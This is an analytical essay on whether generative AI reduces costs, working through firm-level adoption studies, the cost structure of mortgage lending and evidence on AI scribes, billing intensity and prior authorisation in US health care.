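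The share of companies scoring 5 rose from 3.1% in 2022 to 11.4% in 2025. Outside technology and finance, it rose from 1% to 5.7%. No bank scored 5. The scores are noisy. Among financial companies, the share scoring 5 fell from 9.4% to 3.8% in a single year, and they are unlikely to have removed that much software. Still, industries' average scores match other surveys of AI use reasonably well.

The authors then compared each company with itself over time, adjusting for changes that affected every company in a given year. The table shows their results for companies outside the technology sector, with no sign of AI use as the baseline.

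| Stage of adoption | Revenue per employee | Net profit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 4% lower | 1.7 points lower (not significant) |
| Pilot | 4% lower | 2.7 points lower |
| Used in production | 1% lower (not significant) | 2.4 points higher (not significant) |
| Deeply integrated | No difference | 12.6 points higher |

Revenue per employee dips and recovers, but doesn't rise above where it started. The estimate for deep integration has a margin of error of roughly 7% in either direction, so a 5% gain could easily go undetected. Revenue is also an awkward measure of savings, because if competition forced companies to pass them on, prices would fall and so would revenue per employee, even if each worker got more done.

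Profit margins appear to follow a J-curve, but I would not rely on this result, which the study describes only as a correlation. The estimated gain of 12.6 percentage points would double the average company's margin of about 12%, and AI is unlikely to have done that in three years. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached the stage where this gain appears, and the correlation may exist because successful companies adopt more AI. The early dip is also no longer statistically significant when companies are compared only with others in the same sector.

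Yu and colleagues also give an example of why stock prices are a poor guide to hidden investment. Shares in Allbirds, a shoe company, rose more than 600% after it announced it would rename itself NewBird AI.

Executives' own reports are not much more encouraging. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, and that share was flat. Together, the evidence rules out large, general gains by 2025. It fits either the falling part of a J-curve or a technology that helps individual workers without making most companies more efficient.

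### How to tell late from never

If the savings are only late, some signs should appear before costs fall across the industry. The table lists four signs to check for in a regulated industry, with the mortgage evidence so far.

| What to watch | If savings are late | If they never come | Mortgages so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per loan, in years with similar volume | Falls a few years after lenders reorganise | Stays flat or rises | Loans per production employee per month fell from 2.6 in 2013 to about 1.9 in 2025 |
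| Cost gap between lenders that reorganised early and the rest | Widens | Stays small | The gap between the most and least profitable lenders has widened, for unknown reasons |
| Spending on software and redesign | Rises, then levels off as other costs fall | Keeps rising | Technology doubled from 2% to 4% of costs in the three years to 2023 |
| Steps that rules and loan buyers require | Disappear once software does them reliably | Stay or multiply | Mixed |

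Work per loan is the most useful of these, because wages, house prices and credit report fees don't affect it. It also counts most heavily against the idea that the older software will still produce savings. Most lenders had automated underwriting long before 2021, so the gains should have appeared by then, but fulfilment hours per loan had more than doubled.

Some of those hours were probably hidden investment, as in the J-curve. If lenders spent two dollars on training and redesign for every dollar of the $280 per loan they added to their technology bills, that would be another $560 per loan. But the underwriters' extra hours seem to have gone mostly into checking individual files, which is a running cost. A carefully checked file may protect the lender from a repurchase demand, but it doesn't make the next loan any cheaper, so there's no reason to expect that checking to pay off later.

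The widening gap between lenders is more hopeful, since it could mean that a few have reorganised well and the others haven't yet copied them. It could equally come from better timing of layoffs or a different mix of loans. Telling these explanations apart would require grouping lenders by when they reorganised, and the published figures aren't broken down that way.

The factory comparison doesn't hold for required steps. When an old factory wore out, its owner could build whatever seemed best. Outsiders, however, set much of a mortgage lender's process. No lender can drop the Closing Disclosure's three-day wait or rewrite Fannie Mae's guide, and those rules stay in place until someone decides to change them. Fannie Mae did so for some checks in 2016, but that was one buyer and a few steps. I expect savings in regulated industries to stay "late" indefinitely unless regulators and buyers remove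 steps as the software improves.

Generative AI has had too little time for this test. In manufacturing, gains showed up among companies that had used AI for about four years or more. If lending is similar, lenders that reorganised around generative AI in 2025 or 2026 should need noticeably fewer hours per loan by about 2030. A reasonable threshold is the 2013 rate of 2.6 loans per production employee per month, in a year when the average company again makes 7,000 to 8,000 loans. That is more than a third above the 2025 rate. The threshold should be a little lower if home-purchase loans still make up most of the business, because they take more work than refinances.

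## How much could generative AI take off the cost of a mortgage?

Independent lenders spent an average of $12,209 on each retail loan in 2025. If generative AI halved the cost of processing, underwriting and closing a loan, the lender would save about $1,221, or 10%, before paying for the AI. Sales accounts for 60% of the cost, so a much larger saving would require lenders to change how they find borrowers and pay loan officers.

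### The loan file, task by task

In the 2010s, software could already read some of a borrower's documents, but it relied on familiar layouts. It could read a pay stub from a big payroll company, while a photographed one from a small restaurant would usually go to a human processor. Current models can read unfamiliar layouts and notice problems such as a missing page in a bank statement. Jensen reports in *The Race To Reinvent Mortgage Origination* that an assistant from Bevri.ai, a start-up that sells software to mortgage brokers, can spot an expired pay stub within minutes and ask the borrower for a newer one. Much of the saving comes from not having to contact the borrower again days later. The underwriter still has to accept the documents, and the lender still promises the loan's buyer that they are sound.

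Calculating income is easy for a salaried employee and much harder for a business owner. If a tax return shows a profit of $70,000 after $15,000 of depreciation, an underwriter will usually add the depreciation back, because the business didn't pay out that money during the year, and then judge whether the resulting $85,000 is likely to last. Older software could do the sum once somebody had typed in the figures. Current models can find the figures in the return and draft the calculation, but it isn't clear how often lenders rely on them for difficult cases. Ralo, an AI-based mortgage brokerage, told Jensen that it had automated nearly all of a processor's job but was still working on tax returns and employment checks. Freddie Mac reported in 2025 that more than 1,000 lenders had used its new income calculator about 15,000 times, or roughly 15 times each. Fannie Mae accepts the risk of error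 in some of its own automated checks, but a lender that uses another company's model remains liable for the result.

Clearing underwriting conditions takes more judgement. Suppose the underwriting system flags a $12,000 deposit, and the borrower explains in a letter that it came from selling a car. Older software could record that the letter had arrived, but a current model can compare it with the bank statement and the bill of sale, and draft a note on whether the dates and amounts agree. The underwriter then decides whether the explanation is good enough. Vikas Rao, who runs the mortgage software company Dark Matter, describes this as a move from doing tasks to reviewing them (Sexton, 2026, *How new technology is taking aim at record loan production costs*).

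Compliance software has long handled rules that come down to dates and amounts, such as the deadline for sending a Loan Estimate. It was less useful for signed closing papers, so lenders paid people to check them. Dark Matter's tool looks for missing pages or signatures and figures that don't match, and it shows reviewers only the problems it finds. This saves time only if the lender trusts the files the tool doesn't flag, and a lender that fears repurchase demands may check those too. That fear may be easing, since Freddie Mac's *Reducing Risk and Costs While Advancing Efficiency* (2026) puts repurchase demands 64% below their 2023 peak.

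Older chatbots and phone menus followed scripts, so a borrower with an unusual question soon needed a person. Current models can hold a conversation, look up the loan and explain what is missing. Rocket Companies, which owns the online lender Rocket Mortgage, handles 800,000 chats a month automatically and places 2 million outbound calls, according to its *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). The law limits what the software may tell borrowers. Penny, an AI assistant from the start-up Copperlane, collects documents and answers routine questions, but it has no loan officer's licence and passes any request for a rate to a human.

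Some of the most impressive figures on customer service come from loan servicing, which means collecting payments and looking after the loan once it has closed. Rocket's voice system answered over a million servicing calls within three months of its launch in 2026, and staff would otherwise have had to help with more than half of them, according to Pulse 2.0's *Rocket Companies*. Newrez, another large lender, has a chatbot that resolves more than 80% of customers' issues. It seems to do much the same work, since Newrez services about 4 million loans. Servicing has its own costs, so a cheaper call centre doesn't lower the cost of making a loan.

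Lenders used to find customers by buying lists of leads, ranking them with software and sending form emails. A loan officer then called the likely ones. Rocket now uses AI to contact potential borrowers, ask whether they qualify and follow up. Rocket also issues pre-approval letters, which tell a house seller how much the buyer can probably borrow, without a loan officer's help. Copperlane's assistant drafts pre-approval findings, which a loan officer reviews before the borrower sees them. At both companies, a licensed person still handles the later advice and the rate.

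Rocket says that borrowers who go through its automated qualification are 2.5 times as likely to take out a loan as leads that go directly to a loan officer. Some of that difference comes from screening out people who don't qualify. If half of all leads don't qualify and the software removes them, the rate among the rest doubles even if the lender makes no extra loans. A more useful figure is Rocket's claim that its automated contacts bring in more than $1 billion of lending a month that it might otherwise have missed, which would be about 6% of its volume in late 2025.

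### Why faster paperwork has a limit

The effect of all this on total cost depends on how much each part costs to begin with. The proportional fall in the total is:

fall in total cost = (*s*₁ × *r*₁) + (*s*₂ × *r*₂) + (*s*₃ × *r*₃) − *n*

Each *s* is one part's share of the cost, and each *r* is the proportional fall in that part's cost. The last term, *n*, is the lender's new spending on checking, model fees and governance, as a share of the old total. For the average independent lender, the shares are 0.6 for sales, 0.2 for fulfilment and 0.2 for production support and corporate costs combined.

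Fulfilment is 20% of the cost of making a loan, so halving it saves 10% of the total, or $1,221 on a loan that costs $12,209 to make. Sales is 60%, so cutting it by a quarter saves 15%, or $1,831. The table shows the effect of AI getting better at fulfilment while everything else stays the same, ignoring new costs.

| Fall in fulfilment cost | Saving per loan | Share of total cost | Cost that remains |
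|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,221 | 10% | $10,988 |
| 75% | $1,831 | 15% | $10,378 |
| 90% | $2,198 | 18% | $10,011 |
| 100% | $2,442 | 20% | $9,767 |

Further progress in the models saves less and less. After the first halving, fulfilment makes up only 11% of the remaining cost, so halving it again saves less than 6%. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that the parts of a program that don't get faster limit how fast the whole can run.

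The same limit applies within fulfilment. Copperlane claims that its assistant can cut processors' workloads by 80%. Processors supplied about 12 of the 22 hours of fulfilment labour per retail loan in 2021, so an 80% cut would remove about 45% of those hours. Even if the claim is entirely true, the lender would save roughly $1,100 per loan, or 9% of the total cost, and somewhat less if processors earn less than underwriters.

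Some people in the industry expect much more. Freddie Mac surveyed 500 loan officers and underwriters in late 2023, and most thought a fully digital process could reduce the cost per loan by as much as 40%. Eliminating fulfilment altogether would achieve half of that reduction. To achieve the other half, lenders would have to cut all their other costs, including sales, by a quarter.

Production support and corporate costs are a reasonable target, because some of that work is also reading documents. Cutting them by a quarter would save $610. But they also include executives' pay and the parent company's overheads, which a model that reads tax returns does little to reduce.

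That leaves the $7,330 that independents spend on sales. Copperlane says its assistant lets loan officers handle more than twice as many loans. Whether that saves the lender money depends on how it pays its loan officers. Suppose an officer earns 100 basis points, or $3,420, on an average loan, and an AI assistant raises the number of loans the officer closes from five a month to ten. If the commission rate stays the same, the officer's income doubles and the lender's cost per loan barely changes. If the lender cuts the rate to 60 basis points, the officer's monthly income still rises from $17,100 to about $20,500, and the lender saves $1,368 per loan.

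Arjun Lalwani, a co-founder of Ralo, expects something like this. He told Jensen that commissions of 100 to 300 basis points can't last once AI does much of a loan officer's work, and that he would rather pay a good salary. Established lenders may find this change difficult because loan officers often bring in customers through real estate agents they know, and can take those relationships to a rival that still pays the old rate. Faster work also doesn't create more home buyers. If every loan officer could handle twice as many loans, they would compete harder for the same customers, and lenders might spend some of the savings on advertising.

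UWM, the largest wholesale lender, sells its mortgages through independent brokers. In November 2026 it presented its third-quarter results alongside an AI push aimed at those brokers, according to *UWM delivers Q3 results with a clear AI-first play for brokers* (Once, 2026). If such tools make brokers more productive, the brokers will see the first savings, and UWM's own cost per loan may not change much.

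If AI doesn't reduce sales costs, it could cut the cost of a mortgage by at most about 20% through fulfilment, plus perhaps 5% through support. Large reductions therefore require AI to change how mortgages are sold as well as how the paperwork is done.

### What the AI itself costs

The largest new cost is probably the time staff spend checking the AI's work. An independent lender spends $2,442 per loan on fulfilment, which takes about 22 hours of labour, so each hour costs roughly $110 including overheads. Halving those hours would save $1,221, but three hours of review would reduce that saving by about $330.

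Model fees are harder to estimate. Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so fees rise with the number of pages a model reads. *Lenders share their roadblocks and tailwinds in scaling* (Martinez, 2026) reports that mortgage companies have moved from encouraging staff to use AI to managing what they spend on it, a practice they call "tokenomics".

Brian Woodring, chief information officer at Newrez, predicts that token costs will rise four- or fivefold. In Sexton (2026), *AI costs are about to rise sharply and mortgage companies aren't ready*, he argues that venture capital now subsidises the model makers, which will have to show profits as they go public. He also thinks most lenders overpay by using the most powerful model for every task, when a cheaper one could extract the figures from a bank statement. Prices for a given level of ability have mostly fallen so far,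 which counts against his forecast for lenders that don't need the newest model. Bills can still rise if lenders use models for more tasks or process the same file many times.

The effect of a rise in AI prices depends on how much lenders already spend on AI. Technology makes up about 4% of the cost of a loan, or $490. If AI fees were a tenth of that, or $49 per loan, a fivefold price rise would add $196, about a sixth of what halving fulfilment costs would save. If AI fees were half of technology spending, the same rise would add $980 and cancel most of the saving.

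Some lenders hope to avoid vendors' prices by having AI write their software, but Lee (2026) reports in *How in-house AI coding risks unexpected token, upkeep costs* that the cost of building such tools is surprising many companies. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2026) warns about technical debt, meaning shortcuts in software that make it harder and riskier to change later. Its examples include Southwest Airlines, whose outdated crew-scheduling systems contributed to a breakdown in 2022 that disrupted over 16,900 flights and cost more than $750 million. Technical debt would be a serious problem for a mortgage lender, because Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and regulators keep revising their requirements and the software has to change with them.

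Buying separate tools may not save money either. Rao, who sells an all-in-one alternative, says lenders often pay for programs they hardly use. He also says Dark Matter's products often account for less than 2% of what a lender spends on a loan, which would be less than $245.

A lender that uses AI also needs a policy for governing it, contracts that cover vendors' models and a review of its own privacy rules. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac expect lenders to know enough about their vendors' AI to certify that it complies, but vendors are reluctant to reveal how it works, according to National Mortgage Professional's *What Two Mortgage Attorneys Want You To Know*. MBA Newslink's *AI in SaaS* adds that relying on an outside company's model can make decisions hard to trace and audit.

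Much of this work costs about the same for any lender, so small lenders pay more per loan. If it takes $400,000 a year in staff time and outside reviews, that is $55 per loan at the average independent lender, which closed 7,273 loans in 2025, and $400 per loan at a lender that closes 1,000.

The next table combines $330 for checking, $49 for model fees and $55 for governance, about $435 in all. These figures are illustrative, and readers can substitute better ones.

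| What AI achieves | Saving before new costs | Saving after new costs |
|---|---|---|
| Halves fulfilment | $1,221 (10%) | $786 (6%) |
| Also cuts support and corporate costs by a quarter | $1,831 (15%) | $1,396 (11%) |
| Also cuts sales costs by a quarter | $3,663 (30%) | $3,228 (26%) |

Costs that AI doesn't affect could also offset some of the savings. Lenders' spending on appraisals, credit reports and similar items, net of what borrowers pay, rose by over 50% on retail loans between 2021 and 2025, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association. That added at least $140 per loan to a base of about $281. The same spending nearly doubled on loans that lenders make directly by phone or online.

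### Freddie Mac's $1,700

The most widely quoted estimate of what technology saves comes from Freddie Mac, which is promoting its own tools. It says on its website that lenders who make full use of the digital tools in its automated underwriting system now spend $1,700 less per loan. Two years earlier the figure was $1,500. Inflation explains a little less than half of the increase, since $1,500 in 2023 is worth nearly $1,600 in 2025 dollars.

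Freddie Mac explained in 2024 how it had arrived at the earlier figure. It compared two groups of retail lenders that sold it loans in the third quarter of 2023. Heavy users applied its tools to at least 75% of those loans, and light users to less than 60%. The heavy users spent about $10,800 per loan and the light users about $12,300. *Freddie Touts Cost Savings for Lenders With its Tools* (Hollier, 2026) describes the newer figure as a comparison with lenders that don't use the tools, but in the 2024 study even the light users may have used them on more than half of their loans.

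Much of that gap probably reflects better management or easier loans. Heavy users had an average profit margin of 3.7%, while light users lost 6.3%. Freddie Mac also waives the appraisal only on certain loans, so a lender with many straightforward borrowers will use the waiver more often. Costs vary between lenders for other reasons too. In the same quarter, the 25% of lenders with the lowest costs spent about $6,900 per loan and the 25% with the highest spent about $16,500, so a $1,500 gap could easily have several causes.

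Freddie Mac estimates that its best combination of tools saves only $574 per loan. Staff costs account for $388 of that, or about 3% of an independent lender's total cost per loan. But Freddie Mac also says the combination saves 12.3 hours of work, more than half of the 22 hours that fulfilment took in 2021. If lenders needed half as many people, they would save about three times as much as Freddie Mac estimates. Either the tools save fewer hours than it says, or its dollar figure is too low.

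Part of the time saving comes from waiving the appraisal, which has little to do with software reading documents. The waiver saves more than seven days, compared with about one day for the tool that assesses income and assets. Freddie Mac can offer the waiver because it buys the loan and is willing to do without an appraisal, so a start-up selling an equally good model couldn't offer it. Freddie Mac estimates that borrowers have saved nearly $2.6 billion in appraisal fees since 2017, but those savings barely affect the lender's cost per loan.

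### What lenders have achieved

Rocket claims the largest productivity gain of any large lender. In the last quarter of 2025 it made nearly $50 billion of loans, about as much as in the first quarter of 2022, and its chief executive, Varun Krishna, said it had done so with half the head count. Rocket Companies' *2025 Annual Report* credits technology with doubling the production team's capacity. If the average independent lender could also halve its staff per loan, at the same pay per person, it would save about a third of its cost per loan, because staff account for two-thirds of that cost.

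But early 2022 is a flattering starting point, because many lenders were still overstaffed after the 2021 boom. Rocket probably cut some jobs because there was no longer any work for them. Comparing dollars also overstates the number of loans, because the industry's average loan grew by about 11% between 2022 and 2025. If Rocket's average loan grew at the same rate, it closed about 10% fewer loans than in early 2022.

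Rocket's mix of business also changed. Interest rates fell to a three-year low in late 2025, and many homeowners refinanced. More than half of Rocket's refinances came from borrowers whose loans it already serviced, compared with 30% in late 2020. Rocket says these customers cost almost nothing to acquire, and it had just gained more of them by buying Mr. Cooper, a very large mortgage servicer, that October. Rocket also bought finished loans from other lenders, which takes far less labour than making them. This correspondent lending accounted for about $6 billion of the $42 billion in loans on which it locked rates that quarter.

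Rocket's expenses don't settle how much generative AI could take off the cost of a mortgage. They rose from $1.09 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $2.52 billion a year later, according to AlphaStreet's *Rocket Companies Inc Ecosystem Expansion and Margin Dynamics*. The two figures are mostly not comparable, because Rocket bought Redfin, a property listings site and estate agency, and Mr. Cooper in between. Rocket Companies (2026) also reports $140 million of cost savings at Redfin, but these came from combining the two businesses.

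Rocket's pay bill of $1.19 billion was about 2.4% of the amount it lent that quarter. The average independent lender spent about the same share of its retail lending on production staff alone. Rocket's bill also covers Redfin's agents and the people who service millions of loans, so its production staff must cost a smaller share than average. Some of that advantage comes from its scale, its existing customers and the loans that outside brokers bring in. Online lenders such as Rocket already seemed to have lower costs than other independents in 2020, before generative AI.

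The extra $1 billion a month that Rocket attributes to automated contacts should lower its cost per loan by spreading its overheads over more loans. If half of its costs are fixed, 6% more loans would cut the cost of each by about 3%, or roughly $370 for a lender with the average independent's costs. The industry as a whole benefits less, because when Rocket wins a borrower who would otherwise have gone to another lender, that lender has to spread its overheads over fewer loans. Spreading overheads lowers the industry's cost per loan only when the borrower would not otherwise have taken out a loan.

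Start-ups claim larger reductions. Lalwani told Jensen that in early testing Ralo's cost was at most a quarter of the industry average of $11,800, or no more than $2,950 per loan. Ralo began making its own loans in March 2026, and its two founders run the whole operation, so the result depends heavily on whether they count a normal salary for themselves. Ralo is also a broker, so its costs are not directly comparable with those of a lender that funds loans and remains responsible for them after selling them.

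The prices charged by Pylon, whose systems Ralo uses, are better evidence. Large lenders pay $10,000 a month plus $1,250 per loan, which covers underwriting, processing, closing and credit reports. At Pylon's minimum of 100 loans a month, that is $1,350 per loan, about $1,090 less than the average independent spends on fulfilment alone. The difference is 9% of total cost, close to what halving fulfilment costs would save. Pylon may be charging less than its costs to win customers, and a lender that uses it would still need some staff to oversee the work. But on paper, a lender can get close to the 10% saving today.

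Industry averages don't yet show savings from generative AI. The Mortgage Bankers Association put the cost per loan at $10,936 in the second quarter of 2026, about the same as a year earlier, and it rose again in the third quarter. But a gradual change wouldn't be visible in these figures. If a fifth of lenders had already halved their fulfilment costs, the average would have fallen by only about $220, roughly a third of its rise between the second and third quarters.

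## What has AI done to costs in health care, bank compliance and law?

American health care offers better evidence on generative AI than mortgage lending does, because hospitals have adopted it widely and researchers have tested it in randomised trials. The nonprofit Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a survey in which every large health system had adopted AI tools for clinical notes. There is less evidence on bank compliance and law, and little of it concerns what customers pay.

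### Billing after electronic records

After an American doctor sees a patient, staff turn the notes into standard codes, send them to the insurer, and deal with any questions or refusals. Supporters of electronic health records, which spread quickly after 2009, hoped that keeping notes and bills in one system would make this cheaper.

*Administrative Costs Associated With Physician Billing and Insurance-Related Activities at an Academic Health Care System* (Tseng, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) traced claims through a large health system that already had certified electronic records. Billing for a primary care visit took 13 minutes of work and cost $20.49, or 14.5% of the doctor's revenue from the visit. Billing cost $61.54 for an emergency visit, about a quarter of the revenue, and $215.10 for an operation with a hospital stay. Billing was still expensive with electronic records, but the study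 had no figures from before they were introduced, so it couldn't show whether billing had become cheaper.

Lim, Patel and colleagues (2015), in *The Long-Term Financial and Clinical Impact of an Electronic Health Record*, compared figures from before and after 12 clinicians at one university eye clinic adopted electronic records. Over nine years and 191,360 billable visits, inflation-adjusted net revenue per clinician went from $411,420 to $404,198 a year, which is not a significant change. The mix of high and low billing codes also held steady. The study covers only one clinic, but its result counts against the idea that electronic records always lead to bigger bills.

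Software could do little about the main source of billing and insurance work, which is that every insurer sets its own rules. Four large American insurers together require advance approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but only 3% of those codes need it at all four. Even a hospital that stores its notes perfectly needs staff who know what each insurer requires. *Billing and insurance-related administrative costs in United States' health care* (Jiwani, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) estimates that billing and insurance work cost American insurers and providers about $471 billion in 2012.

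### Trials of AI note-taking

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. Two American universities have published randomised trials of these tools.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of working for two months from November 2024. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. Those with DAX saved 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Doctors used the tools in only about 30% of visits, so Nabla may have saved closer to a third of the note-writing time on each visit where they used it, though they may have picked the visits where it helped most. Doctors also reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally".

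The second trial, Afshar and Baumann's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026), followed 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin for 24 weeks. The practitioners received an AI scribe made by Abridge in three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The scribe cut time spent on notes by 0.34 hours (about 20 minutes) per eight-hour day. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports a 30-minute fall in work outside normal hours and a 20% fall in burnout. But when Afshar and Baumann left out the most extreme 3% of observations, the fall in after-hours work shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

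Neither trial was designed to measure spending. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* (2025) calls for longer studies that examine costs. During Wisconsin's later rollout, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes, people who write up visits remotely, fell from 250 to 35. The health system's spending on them fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who gave one up. But only 12 of the 66 practitioners in Wisconsin's trial had used a human scribe before it, so for most clinicians the software is a new expense that replaces their own unpaid typing.

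Human scribes also save doctors more time than AI does, at least in emergency departments. Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* (2026) describes a review of more than 198,000 emergency visits, in which human scribes saved 3.3 minutes per note and AI saved 1.6. Neither helped doctors see more patients per hour. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that AI saved a similar amount, 72.6 seconds per visit. If an emergency doctor's time costs $200 an hour, AI saves $4 to $5 worth of it per visit, but the hospital gains that money only if it can use the time for something else.

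*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, is the largest study so far, covering 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems between 2023 and 2025. It wasn't randomised, and at four of the five systems clinicians chose whether to use an AI scribe. The study compared changes among the 1,809 adopters with changes among the rest. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes (10%) on notes per eight hours of scheduled patients, but only 13 fewer minutes on the records system as a whole, so they spent some of the saved time on other screens. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Those who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on notes.

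Saving sixteen minutes a day would add up to about 53 hours over 200 full clinic days. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites a saving of only about two hours per doctor per year from another large rollout. Differences in working hours can't explain a gap that large, but light use may explain much of it.

### Do the notes lead to bigger bills?

American insurers pay for most office visits according to a code from 1 to 5, with higher codes for longer or more complex visits. In 2025 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, paid about $90 for a level 3 follow-up visit and about $125 for a level 4. The notes have to justify the code, so an AI scribe that writes down everything the doctor considered can support a higher code for the same visit.

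| Study | Comparison | Change in billing |
|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Adopters and non-adopters at five health systems | $167 more per clinician a month |
| UCSF | 698 adopters and 867 non-adopters at one health system | 5.8% more billed work, about $254 per doctor a month |
| Aslim and colleagues | Doctors before and after they got access, at one network | About 20% more billed work per month |
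| Trilliant Health | Six health systems over time, with no comparison group | High-level codes up 7–12 points for existing patients |

The second row comes from a study by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The third comes from *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* by Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), and the fourth from *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* by Trilliant Health, an analytics company. The first two dollar figures use Medicare's rates, and private insurers often pay more.

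Extra patients seem to explain most of the increase in the first two studies. The $167 in Rotenstein and colleagues' study is about $79 per additional visit, which is less than Medicare pays for a level 3 follow-up, so there is no obvious sign that doctors billed higher codes. In the UCSF study, doctors with scribes saw 0.8 more patients a week and billed 1.81 more units of work. If a typical visit is worth about 1.5 units, the additional patients account for about two-thirds of the extra units.

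Aslim and colleagues' estimate is much larger. Doctors got access to Abridge's scribe at different times and didn't know the date in advance, which makes the comparison fairer than one between doctors who volunteered and doctors who refused. After getting access, they had five or six more visits a month, and about three more visits a month at level 4 or 5. Aslim and colleagues argue that the higher levels reflect care the doctors really gave, because the scribe records each visit more completely. That is plausible, but billing records can't establish it, because a fuller note produces the same higher code whether the doctor did more or just wrote more down.

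In Wisconsin, professional coders reviewed 6,110 notes and scored how well they supported the final diagnosis codes. Notes written with the AI scored 6.87 out of 10, and the others scored 5.94. This suggests that some of the extra billing corrects earlier under-coding, although the review did not cover the level of the visit.

Trilliant Health's figures are the weakest evidence that scribes caused the change. High-level codes became much more common at the six systems between 2018 and 2024, but most scribes arrived late in that period, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021 to put more weight on medical decisions and time. Level 4 visits also rose nationally, from 38.5% of follow-up visits in doctors' offices in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023, before many of those offices had a scribe.

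Estimates from interested parties are higher. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports a gain of $1,004 per clinician a month at one health system, based on a review of customers of Suki, which sells scribes. Blue Health Intelligence, the data arm of the Blue Cross insurers, estimates that about $2.3 billion in extra spending is linked to more aggressive coding, including $663 million for hospital stays, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. The hospital figure is based on claims for about 62 million members over the three years to March 2025, according to Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million*. That is roughly $11 per member for the whole period.

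PwC's *Medical cost trend* forecasts that the cost of treating people with employer insurance will rise 9% in 2027, based on interviews and surveys with actuaries at 27 health plans. According to DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026), nearly 70% of the actuaries put AI documentation and coding tools among their top three cost pressures. PwC attributes more of the increase to labour, supplies and greater use of care than to these tools. It also raised its estimate for 2026 to 9%, so it doesn't expect costs to rise faster in 2027.

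Data on the period when scribes became common are still missing. Insurers and providers at a Peterson workshop agreed that billing intensity had risen, especially in 2025, but Axios reported in April 2026 that there were no good figures for that year. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health is leading a nationwide study of scribes and spending. For now, a rise in billing of a few per cent among adopters seems likely, but it is unknown how much of it reflects better care or more accurate records.

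### Insurers respond

Some insurers are already reducing payments for visits they think are coded too high. In October 2025 Cigna began automatically paying for many mid- and high-level visits at one level lower unless the notes clearly supported the original code, and Aetna Better Health runs similar reviews. Other insurers compare each doctor's codes with those of doctors who have similar patients. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors protested, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict AI-driven payment reductions.

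Hospitals respond to insurers' complaints by arguing that insurers also gain from how they code patients' illnesses. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers cover Medicare patients and receive more money for sicker ones. It cites an estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers that insurers' coding practices contributed to $40 billion in overpayments. The association represents hospitals, but the federal government has also pursued insurers over these practices.

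Clinics without AI scribes could lose the most. If insurers cut what they pay for all level 4 visits, a rural practice that never bought the software would lose income without having gained any from it earlier. The Peterson Health Technology Institute notes that providers without these tools are more often small, rural and independent.

### When both sides automate

In prior authorisation, where an insurer has to approve a treatment before the patient receives it, insurers and providers can both cut their cost per task while total spending rises. Providers use AI to write requests and appeals, and insurers use it to sort and assess them. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, or about $70 together.

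Suppose AI halves the cost for both, to $35 a round. If requests still take one round on average, the system saves $35 per request. If cheap appeals and automatic queries raise the average to two rounds, the saving disappears, and at three rounds each request costs $105. Insurers, providers, investors and officials at the Peterson workshop described such "bot wars", in which automated messages multiply. They spoke anonymously and nobody counted the messages, so this is only testimony. The institute found no evidence that AI had lowered the average cost per claim once the cost of the software was included.

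Approvals can affect costs even more than paperwork does. Prior authorisation may reduce medical and drug spending by up to 5%. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024, or about 1.6 per member, and received roughly $15,000 per member. Saving $35 on each decision would be worth $56 per member a year, while 5% of $15,000 is $750. If AI-written requests won enough extra approvals to undo 8% of that reduction, the extra treatment would cancel out the savings on paperwork. If prior authorisation cuts spending by only 2%, undoing about a fifth of the reduction would be enough. Some of the extra treatment would be worth having. Patients and doctors won 82% of their appeals against Medicare Advantage refusals, though they appealed only 12% of the refusals.

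Billing works in a similar way. If an AI scribe saves 1.6 minutes on each of 100 visits, the time saved is worth about $530 at $200 an hour. If ten of those visits are also billed at level 4 instead of level 3, insurers and patients pay about $350 more. The provider's cost per visit falls, but their spending rises. Most of the extra $350 is a transfer to the provider, but the insurer's review software and the provider's appeals use up resources without providing any care. Neither side can safely stop first, because a hospital that gives up its coding software will lose money if the insurer keeps its review software.

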